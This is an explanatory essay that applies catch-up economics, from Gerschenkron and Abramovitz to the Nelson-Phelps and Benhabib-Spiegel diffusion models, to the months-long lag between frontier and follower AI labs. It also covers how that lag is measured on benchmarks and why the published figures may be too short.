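# What catch-up economics predicts about the gap between frontier and follower AI labs

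## Frontier labs, follower labs and the economics of catching up

Catch-up economics studies how poorer countries and less productive firms close the gap with richer and more productive ones, and why many never do. Its central idea is that a latecomer can grow faster than a leader by adopting methods the leader had to invent. Economists have argued for decades over when this happens.

The same question now arises among AI developers. A few frontier labs have models at or near the highest capability anywhere, and follower labs reach each level of capability later. The lag, or the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's current capability, has so far stayed short.

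### How developers build a large model, and who leads

A large model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training sets automatically. To develop a new model, researchers first train many small models to find out which designs, data and settings work. The developer then carries out one main training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During this run, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the weights. The developer then makes the model useful by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for solving problems that a computer can check, such as programming tasks. Most frontier labs keep the weights on their own servers and sell access by subscription or through a programming interface.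 Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

Every stage uses compute, the chips and computing time that go into experiments, training and serving users. A lab with many customers has to divide its chips between serving them and doing research. Researchers keep finding methods and data that reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data used with it. If a lab's methods are twice as efficient as a rival's, its 50,000 chips give it the same effective compute as the rival's 100,000 chips of the same kind.

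A training method works for every lab that knows it, whereas a chip running one lab's experiment cannot run another's at the same time. This difference matters a great deal for catching up. Economists use the word "spillover" for knowledge that one organisation produces and others use without paying its full cost.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). These labs also have stronger unreleased models, so a ranking of public models can understate their lead. Among the followers, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months. Some Western firms, such as Meta, also trail despite very large budgets.

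### The advantage of backwardness

The modern idea of catching up owes much to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's essay "Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective", published in 1952 and reprinted in a book of the same name (Gerschenkron 1962). He argued that backward countries often industrialised differently because they were backward, so Marx was only half right that the industrially advanced country shows the less developed one its future. Backward countries could grow faster by borrowing the newest machinery, and they organised industry in other ways. They also lacked capital and experienced entrepreneurs, which large investment banks supplied in Germany and the state supplied in Russia.

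Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, turned the idea into a hypothesis that economists could test. Suppose that a country's productivity depends only on the technology built into its machines. A leader that replaces a twenty-year-old machine gains twenty years of technical progress. A follower whose machine is just as old, but was already fifteen years out of date when installed, gains thirty-five years by buying the newest model. The larger this backlog of unused technology, the larger the possible jump. Each jump reduces the backlog, so the follower's growth slows as it nears the leader.

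Abramovitz attached a condition to this. A country also needs what he called "social capability", because whatever kept it behind may also keep it from using the leader's technology. Social capability includes technical competence, for which years of schooling are a rough measure, and institutions, such as financial markets that can fund large enterprises and experience in running them. A country has the most room for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". Even then, the pace depends on how easily knowledge spreads, how freely workers move between industries and how much firms invest.

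He conceded that nobody knows quite what social capability means or how to measure it. This is a weakness because anyone who infers a country's capability from its later success can explain any outcome afterward but can't predict it.

Abramovitz used the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. Countries that started lower grew faster, and the rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Among the 15 countries other than the United States, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.5 to 0.15. These followers converged on one another, but on average they made no net gain on the United States in more than a century.

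The followers also did not catch up steadily. Their average gap behind the United States widened by 39 percent between 1938 and 1950, then narrowed rapidly for about a quarter of a century. Abramovitz attributed this rapid catch-up to three things that had not coincided before: a large technological backlog, better-educated and more experienced workforces, and open markets with high investment.

### Do followers converge?

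Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, fitted a line through the same 16 countries:

growth rate (percent a year, 1870–1979) = 5.25 − 0.75 × ln(output per work-hour in 1870)

The equation accounted for 88 percent of the variation in growth. It implies that a country that started with twice the productivity of another grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly (0.75 × ln 2 ≈ 0.52). In 1870 Australia, the leader, produced about eight times as much per hour as Japan, which was last. By 1979 Japan was still last, but the new leader, the United States, produced only about twice as much per hour.

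Baumol was surprised by how little room the fit seemed to leave for national policy. He explained the fit by spillover. When industry in one country adopts a better method, competitors abroad have to obtain it, imitate it or find a substitute, so in the long run every country that makes similar products benefits. A country that makes no cars, for example, gains nothing from a better car-building robot.

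He then looked at 72 countries between 1950 and 1980 and did not find the same pattern. Countries that started richer grew slightly faster on average, and some of the poorest grew most slowly. Baumol concluded that there were perhaps three "convergence clubs" (the industrial market economies, the centrally planned economies and a middle-income group), and that the poorest countries belonged to none of them.

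The most damaging criticism concerned how the 16 countries were selected. Maddison had compiled long records for countries that were rich when he was writing. Any country in the sample that was poor in 1870 must have grown fast to be rich by 1979, and countries that stayed poor were left out. A sample chosen this way will show convergence whether or not latecomers in general catch up. Abramovitz had admitted that his sample was biased for this reason. Baumol had answered an early version of the objection by picking the richest countries of 1950 and of 1960 and tracking them forward. These groups still converged, though less strongly.

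De Long (1988), in a comment also titled *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, applied the remedy to the full century by choosing countries that looked rich enough in 1870 to be candidates for growth. This added countries such as Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, and dropped Japan. Estimated convergence fell by nearly half. De Long also pointed to errors in the 1870 figures. If the records understate a country's starting level, they overstate its growth by the same amount, and the country appears to have caught up when it has not. Allowing for errors of moderate size removed most of the remaining convergence.

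In the early 1990s Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared countries while holding constant factors such as schooling and government policy, which help set the income level each country tends towards. They found that countries close about 2 percent of the gap to their own long-run level each year, a pattern called conditional convergence. At that speed a country needs about 35 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.02) to close half the gap. A country with poor schools and weak institutions may already be near its long-run level and still be far behind the leader.

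Unconditional convergence, in which poor countries catch up without any such adjustment, seemed to begin later. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, reported that poorer countries had been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s, mainly because their growth had accelerated. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, dated convergence from 2000 and attributed it partly to slower growth at the frontier. *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, a set of teaching slides from 2026, gives the speed since 2000 as 0.36 percent a year. At that rate, halving the gap would take roughly 190 years.

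Even this modest result is now in doubt. In January 2026 Patel and colleagues published an essay, *We Were Wrong About Convergence*. According to *Is GDP a kind of factory*, they now think the trend has reversed and poor countries are falling behind again. *Is GDP a kind of factory* also reports the writer David Oks's argument that the whole period of convergence came from China's demand for copper, soybeans, iron and oil, which raised incomes in the countries that exported them until the mid-2010s. If Oks is right, many of the countries that seemed to be catching up were selling more raw materials and had learned rather little from the leaders.

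So the evidence that catch-up happens automatically is poor, but there is much better evidence that latecomers with the right capabilities can catch up, sometimes very fast.

### Where labs resemble countries, and where they do not

Much of this carries over to AI developers. A follower lab can adopt a method that a leader found only after many failed experiments. It also needs something like social capability, which researchers who study firms call absorptive capacity. This is the ability to recognise, understand and use outside knowledge, and a firm builds it by doing its own research. Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. Abramovitz noted that as gaps narrow, followers take the lead in particular branches and old leaders begin to borrow from them. DeepSeek published the training method of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and the frontier labs could read it.

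His account of why the United States stayed ahead for so long may be the most useful parallel. Between 1870 and 1929, the best opportunities were in production that needed large scale and a lot of capital and raw materials, and the United States had more of each. Even followers with capable workforces could not exploit these opportunities as well. Building AI models also requires scale and capital, and compute is the scarce input, so a follower that fully understands the leader's methods may still lack the chips to use them.

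Labs catch up much faster than countries do. Even technologies that spread quickly have taken years to cross borders. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) cites estimates that poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. No AI lab could survive a lag that long for long. Labs catch up quickly partly because they hire each other's staff. Governments in the mercantilist era, as Baumol recalled, often forbade skilled workers to emigrate because they would take their techniques with them. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, instead refuses to enforce most clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor.

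A lab can also raise the money for a much larger training run in a few months, while a country builds up its stock of machines over decades, out of saving and foreign investment. Gerschenkron's substitutes for missing capital have rough counterparts among AI labs. Alibaba and Meta pay for their models out of their other businesses, and the hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek. But the money helps only once it has paid for working data centres, and governments can restrict who buys the chips.

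The biggest difference between countries and AI labs is how easily a follower can learn from the leader's product. A country that imports a car learns how to build one only after its engineers take it apart and work out how to make the pieces. A lab can train its own model on a rival model's answers to millions of questions, a practice called distillation. Selling access to a model therefore gives rivals a way to copy its capabilities, and the leader cannot prevent this completely without giving up its customers.

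Economists usually measure gaps in income, while people discussing AI labs usually measure them in months, and one gap can widen while the other stays the same. If a follower trails by ten years and the leader grows at 2 percent a year, the follower's income is 18 percent below the leader's. If both grow at 18 percent a year with the same ten-year delay, it is 81 percent below. Coefficient Giving uses this arithmetic to argue that poor countries would fall further behind in income if AI sped up growth in rich ones, even if they trailed by the same number of years. Similarly, the difference in what two labs' models can do can widen even if the lag between the labs stays constant.

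De Long's objection applies with more force to labs than it did to countries. A country that stagnates stays in the statistics, but a lab that falls too far behind stops training large models, sells itself or loses its people, and then nobody counts it as a follower. Inflection AI, a well-funded American start-up, lost two of its three founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Looking back at the records of only today's best-known followers makes it seem that followers keep up, because the labs that did not are missing. A fairer test would track every lab that had the money, chips and staff to compete at some starting date. The survivors are still the right group to watch for some purposes. For example, the spread of a dangerous capability depends on how soon the fastest follower has it, however many others have dropped out.

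## How large the gap is and how it is measured

A gap in months between a follower and the leader can mean two things. The backward-looking gap, which is the lag described so far, is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability.

### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale and the follower scores 94. The leader has been gaining 2 points a month, and the follower will gain 1. The leader stood at 94 three months ago, so the backward-looking gap is three months. The follower needs six months to reach 100, so the forward-looking gap is six months. For a distance of G points:

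backward-looking gap = G ÷ the leader's past speed

forward-looking gap = G ÷ the follower's future speed

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. Anyone can calculate the backward-looking gap today, but the forward-looking gap is a forecast until the follower has covered that distance.

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ widely, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 shows. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives GPT-5 a score of 150 on its Capabilities Index. The best Chinese model that day, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 144.8. Leading models had passed that level in April 2025, so China was a little under four months behind. But no Chinese model reached 150 until the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026, so the forward-looking gap was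 eight months, about twice what the backward-looking gap would have suggested.

Lags also move in jumps, because labs release new models only every few weeks or months. A follower's lag grows by a month every month until its next release, then drops. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. A lag measured just after a follower's release will therefore be shorter than the follower's average lag.

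### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each one can distinguish between models only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near the maximum. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against judging models from every period by a single set of benchmarks.

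Epoch's index instead links 41 benchmarks into one scale. It borrows from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, models each benchmark score as depending on the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

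Here c is the model's capability, d is the capability at which a model should score 50 percent, and s is how steeply scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with d = 140 and s = 0.2, models at 130, 140, 150 and 160 should score 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. This benchmark separates the first three models well but barely separates models above 160. A harder benchmark with d = 160 separates those better. Scores from models tested on both show how much harder the second one is. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

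Epoch AI scaled its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. On that basis, a follower 8 points behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

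The index combines many abilities into one number, so a specialised model can score low overall even if it is excellent in its field. Epoch scores a model only once it has results on at least four benchmarks, and it revises old scores as new results come in.

Converting a gap in points to months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Before that, it rose by about 6 points a year. An 8-point gap is therefore about 7 months at the current rate (8 ÷ 14 × 12) and 16 months at the earlier one. If a follower stays the same number of points behind while the leader speeds up, its lag in months shrinks.

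### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's longest series compares the best Chinese model with the best American one on every day since 2023. Using data to late 2025, Epoch found that China had been 4 to 14 months behind, and 7 months on average. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

That tolerance can change the measured lag by many months. Between March 2023 and early 2024, the frontier hardly moved beyond OpenAI's GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 0.85 points below GPT-4 in the September 2026 version of the index. If that counts as a match, Qwen2-72B was just over three months behind the American frontier, which first passed its level when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. If it does not, Qwen2-72B was still short of a level that GPT-4 had reached almost 15 months earlier.

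In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap has closed at times, as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model available, until September 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI repeated the estimate for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months and 8 points.

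The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because Epoch changed its method. The October calculation averaged over levels of capability, and could include only the levels that open-weight models had already reached. The May calculation averaged over days. It also used a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leading model in at least 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the estimated lag rose to six months. That is closer to the seven months that 8 points represent at the current pace, and it better indicates how long ago leading models were about as good as the best open-weight models are now.

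The most detailed estimate for a single model is for Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) used early benchmark results to calculate a preliminary score of about 155.5 for K3. That score is between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, which gives a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch later scored K3 at 157.3, which is also between the two models.

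To look forward, scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai to the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Both trends reach that score in late December 2026, about 8.6 and 8.8 months after the announcement. A trend fitted to the best Chinese models from all labs reaches it in March 2027, after 11 months. These gaps differ less from the backward-looking figure than they appear to, because they are counted from April, while that figure is counted to July. When Moonshot released K3 in July, the projected dates were a little over five months and almost eight months away.

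The choice of index affects the measured gap as much as the choice of direction does. Using Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, and to fairly short coding problems, and K3 is strong in both areas. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. SPAR Research (2026) compared metrics more systematically and found that the measured gap between the United States and China varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

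Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, and these figures have shrunk quickly. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the performance gap between top American and Chinese models had largely closed. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures are consistent with a lag of several months, because on a test with a maximum score, the difference between two improving models must eventually shrink, even if one reaches each level half a year after the other.

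The index estimates above all predate GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Evidence from autumn 2026 is thinner but points to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and 6 to 7 months in October for cyber capabilities. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

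*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested the newest models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first. A ranking of new models alone doesn't show how many months the followers are behind. Measuring that also requires testing older frontier models on the same tasks, to find when the frontier scored what the followers score now.

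### Why the published lags are probably too short

Public benchmarks make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train on questions that resemble the public ones, or keep adjusting a model until its score on them rises. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and suggests that the developers of these models tune harder for the public ones.

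A 2026 comparison measured the gap on 17 benchmarks as the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 40 or 45 percent, and an open-weight model passing the same score. The lag was 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

Some of the difference may come from the testing itself. To keep test questions private, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests. Both problems make the gap on private tests look longer than it is. They seem unlikely to explain why it is almost twice as long as the gap on public tests, but they are a reason to treat 8 to 10 months as the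 upper end of the range.

Developers' own figures need even more caution. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of 35 benchmarks. But scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested work with very long documents. Across 194 results that SPAR could check, developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones. American and Chinese labs inflated theirs by similar amounts, so comparing their self-reported scores favours neither side, but comparing a follower's own scores with independent scores for the leader favours the follower.

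Leaders also hold models back, so estimates based on public releases date their progress too late. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have kept other models private for legal or commercial reasons. Safety testing also delays releases, and scaling01 guesses that American labs' more thorough testing could add another month to the real lag. Followers have unreleased models too, but a lab trying to prove it has caught up has less reason to delay a release.

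Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose. Release dates show when the public can first use a capability, but measuring how long a leading lab has had it to itself requires counting from the day the lab's staff could use it.

Two models with the same benchmark score may also need very different amounts of compute to answer the same question. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and scaling01 judged that it also used more reasoning than American models to reach a given result. A lab with fewer chips and a less efficient model can run far fewer copies of the model, so the lab may be further behind in how much useful work it can do than in its best score.

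A few errors make the gap look larger than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought the current gap was overstated because several new open-weight models had too few test results to receive a score. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck. Correcting for errors in both directions lengthens the estimated gap on balance, and a lag of roughly five to eight months for the best follower fits most of the 2026 evidence.

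### The followers that fell away

All of these estimates compare the frontier with whichever follower is best at the time, so De Long's objection about counting only the survivors applies. Choosing the followers at the start is one way to address it. In Epoch AI's data, four followers were within 6 points of the best model at the end of July 2024. The table shows what had happened to them by 13 August 2026, when the best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

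| Follower | Points behind, July 2024 | Points behind, August 2026 | Lag in months, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Mistral | 2.5 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Alibaba | 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Three of the four were still within about six months of the frontier, so followers' ability to keep up is not just a selection effect. But the French company Mistral, which had been second closest, was almost 20 months behind, raising the group's average lag to 9.4 months. The best Chinese model in August was Kimi K3 from Moonshot, which had no model in the index in July 2024. A forecaster choosing the most promising followers then would probably have picked Meta and Mistral and missed Moonshot.

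The table also doesn't show how far Meta fell behind in between. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, remained Meta's highest-scoring model for a year. By early April 2026, almost 19 months had passed since the frontier exceeded that model's level. Meta then released Muse Spark, which immediately cut its lag to under five months.

Starting the comparison earlier gives a harsher result. Six Chinese developers have models from 2023 in the index: Alibaba, Baichuan, DeepSeek, Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI. 01.AI had the highest score of the six at the end of that year, but its last entry dates from March 2024. The last entries from Baichuan and Shanghai AI Lab date from September 2023. Half of the group has therefore dropped out of the comparison, though these labs may still be building models that have too few test results to be included.

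Even among the surviving labs, none has consistently kept the short lag shown in the averages. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the lead among Chinese models changed eight times among Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, sometimes by less than a point. On 23 April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4-Pro, DeepSeek's best model was about 12 months behind the frontier, while the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, was 5 months behind. The best follower's lag stays short partly because several labs take turns in the lead. With fewer serious followers, that lag would probably grow even if each remaining lab improved as fast as before.

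## The basic model of a follower learning from a leader

The best followers have stayed several months behind the frontier, while a few others have dropped further and further back. A simple model from 1966 explains the steady lag, and a later extension explains why the others fell further back.

### Closing a share of the distance

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that education pays because educated people adopt new methods sooner. American farmers with more schooling tended to take up new techniques early because they could judge from the technical literature which ones were promising. Farmers with less schooling sensibly waited until a technique had worked for somebody else.

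The basic model compares the technology in use, A, with the technology that people would use if every new idea spread instantly, T. Later economists applied the same equations to countries, with A as the follower's productivity and T as the leader's. For AI labs, A and T can stand for the effective compute of the follower and the leader.

The leader's level grows at a constant rate λ (lambda):

T(t) = T(0) × e^(λt)

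This is a continuous growth rate, so a leader whose effective compute rises tenfold a year has λ = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The follower learns at a pace proportional to how far behind it is:

change in A per year = φ × (T − A)

Here φ (phi) is the diffusion rate, the share of the remaining distance that the follower closes per unit of time. A φ of 3 per year works out at about 22 percent of a fixed distance in a month. Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's growth rate:

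follower's growth rate = φ × (T/A − 1)

T/A is the capability ratio. A follower level with the leader (T/A = 1) has nothing to learn and doesn't grow. The higher the ratio, the faster the follower grows. If it grows faster than the leader, the ratio falls and the follower slows down. If it grows more slowly, the ratio rises and the follower speeds up. The ratio therefore settles where both grow at the same rate:

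φ × (T/A − 1) = λ, so T/A = 1 + λ/φ

In a time L the leader multiplies its level by e^(λL). Setting this equal to the ratio gives the lag:

lag = ln(1 + λ/φ) ÷ λ

The follower never catches up unless the leader stops advancing, however fast the follower learns. Once the ratio between them is stable, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal.

Suppose that λ = 2.30 and φ = 3. The leader then has 1 + 2.30/3 = 1.77 times the follower's effective compute, and the lag is ln(1.77) ÷ 2.30 = 0.247 years, or 3.0 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a similar lag of 93 days between Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier on 3 December.

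Learning ability matters more when the leader moves faster. In the illustration, a follower that raised φ by 10 percent would end up with about 4 percent more effective compute than otherwise. If the leader's effective compute rose a hundredfold a year, the gain would be about 6 percent. If the leader stood still, there would be no lasting gain, because even a slow learner would eventually catch up. Nelson and Phelps similarly found that education is beneficial in their model only while technology is advancing.

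However, the model greatly overstates how fast newcomers catch up. With φ = 3, a lab that started a year behind the leader would be only 3.3 months behind six months later. At first it would grow almost twelve times as fast as the leader, and no real lab learns at that pace. Nelson and Phelps called their own models "excessively simple".

### A shorter lag can hide a wider gap

The lag and the ratio move in opposite directions when the leader speeds up. The table holds φ at 3 and changes only the leader's speed.

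| Leader's yearly growth in effective compute | Capability ratio | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.37 | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.77 | 3.0 |
| 100-fold | 2.54 | 2.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.30 | 2.1 |

When the leader goes from tenfold to hundredfold growth, its advantage in effective compute doubles, from 77 to 154 percent. But the leader also takes half as long to grow by any given factor, so the lag falls from 3.0 to 2.4 months. Anyone who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up. In this model the lag never exceeds 1/φ, which is 4 months here, and it gets closer to that limit as the leader's growth slows.

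An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the popular argument that when a leading AI developer accelerates, its competitors often catch up sooner because knowledge leaks. In the model, the leader's acceleration shortens the follower's lag in months but does not reduce the difference in what the two labs can do.

How much the ratio widens depends on what stays constant. Nelson and Phelps also tried a simpler model with a fixed lag that depends only on education. In that model, a three-month lag means a ratio of 10^(1/4) = 1.78 when the leader grows tenfold a year, and 100^(1/4) = 3.16 when it grows a hundredfold. They found the model unsatisfactory because in it a large backlog of unused, profitable techniques would not make anyone adopt them faster.

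A fixed lag can nevertheless follow from costs, as Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, showed for countries. The paper is the technical note behind Coefficient Giving's estimates of how AI will affect poor countries. In its model, a firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. The cost of machines halves every h years everywhere, but a poor country faces a machine-to-labour cost ratio k times worse than a rich country's, so each task becomes worth automating there later:

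lag = h × log₂(k)

If k is 10 and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. Meanwhile, the income gap grows. Latham-Proença compared a developing economy where AI starts to boost growth immediately with the same economy where the boost starts ten years later. The boost builds up over 15 years to 16 percentage points a year. After 25 years, the economy without the delay is e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95 times as rich, and the ratio stays constant from then on.

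But this lag stays constant only if h does. If machine costs halved every eighteen months, the lag would be five years, so Latham-Proença treats a very fast take-off with a long lag as unlikely. Similarly, an AI lab that always has half the leader's effective compute trails by 3.6 months if that compute grows tenfold a year, and by 1.8 months if it grows a hundredfold a year.

A falling lag is therefore consistent with either a constant or a rising ratio. The lag in months is the right measure of when a follower will have a particular capability, while the ratio is a better measure of how much more the leader can do today.

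### Adding the follower's own research

In Nelson and Phelps's model the follower only learns. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, let it also do research of its own, which would make it grow at rate g even if it learned nothing. They compared two forms of diffusion, with c as the diffusion rate:

exponential form: follower's growth rate = g + c × (T/A − 1)

logistic form: follower's growth rate = g + c × (1 − A/T)

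The exponential form is Nelson and Phelps's equation with g added. The logistic form multiplies the learning term by A/T, so a follower that is far behind learns less than it would in the exponential form. If the leader is 10 times ahead, learning adds 9c to the follower's growth in the exponential form and 0.9c in the logistic form. If the leader is 100 times ahead, it adds 99c in the exponential form and 0.99c in the logistic form. In the logistic form, learning can never add more than c, however large the gap.

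Benhabib and Spiegel include the damping because distant technologies may be hard to adopt. Frontier methods often suit the frontier's mix of labour and machines, which differs from a poor country's. Similarly, a follower lab may lack the chips that a leader's method needs.

In the exponential form the ratio always settles, at 1 + (λ − g)/c. In the logistic form it settles at

T/A = c ÷ (g + c − λ)

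and only if g + c is greater than λ. Otherwise the follower grows more slowly than the leader even when it learns as much as it can, and it falls behind without limit.

The base case uses λ = 2.30, g = 1.2 and c = 1.5, which are also illustrative. With only its own research, the follower's effective compute would rise about 3.3-fold a year. The ratio settles at 1.5 ÷ (1.2 + 1.5 − 2.30) = 3.75, and the lag is ln(3.75) ÷ 2.30 = 0.57 years, or about 7 months. With the same numbers, the exponential form gives a ratio of 1.73 and a lag of under 3 months.

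The gap in the base case is close to Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of 8 points for the best open-weight models. If a year of frontier progress, about 14 points, corresponds to a tenfold rise in effective compute, an 8-point gap corresponds to a ratio of 10^(8/14) ≈ 3.7 in effective compute.

With the follower's g and c unchanged, a faster leader now has the opposite effect on the lag:

| Leader's yearly growth in effective compute | Capability ratio | Lag in months |
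|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 12-fold | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| 14-fold | 25 | 14.6 |
| 20-fold | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The threshold is e^(1.2 + 1.5), or about 15-fold growth a year. Close to it, small changes in growth have large effects on the lag. Going from 12-fold to 14-fold, for example, adds five months. Anything that lowered g, such as a shortage of chips, would also push the follower towards the threshold.

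If AI speeds up research at both labs, g rises along with λ, but the follower may still fail to keep up. Doubling both in the base case gives λ = 4.6 and g = 2.4, and g + c is then 3.9, which is less than λ. The follower keeps up only if it also learns from the leader faster.

A lag also settles more slowly under the logistic form. In the earlier illustration, a lab that started twelve months behind was 3.3 months behind after half a year. In the base case it would still be 11.4 months behind. Near the settled ratio, the remaining distance to it takes about 21 months to halve. Because a lag can drift for years before settling, we cannot tell from two or three years of a roughly steady lag whether a follower is above the threshold or just below it.

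Neither form perfectly fits the individual labs. Mistral looks like a follower below the threshold, because the exponential form could produce its lag of almost 20 months only if it had almost stopped learning from other labs. Meta's recovery in April 2026 was far too quick for the base case, although a single release can reveal many months of progress.

### Evidence from countries

Benhabib and Spiegel tested which form fits countries better, using data on 84 of them from 1960 to 1995. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, and used average years of schooling to represent a country's ability both to innovate and to learn. Their equation contains a parameter, s, that equals 1 if diffusion is logistic and −1 if it is exponential. In a 2002 draft of the chapter, their main estimate of s was 2.3, which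 was distinguishable from zero only at the 10 percent level and not distinguishable from 1. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, the estimate was about 1.15 but too imprecise to rule out zero. The data favour the logistic form, though not strongly.

The logistic form implies a minimum level of schooling, below which a country falls further behind the leader, the United States. Benhabib and Spiegel put the minimum for 1960 at an average of 1.78 years of schooling among people over 25. Other versions of the equation gave values from 1.29 to 2.75 years. Of the 27 countries below 1.78 years, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria. By 1995 the minimum had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had more schooling and so innovated faster. Only Mali,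 Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

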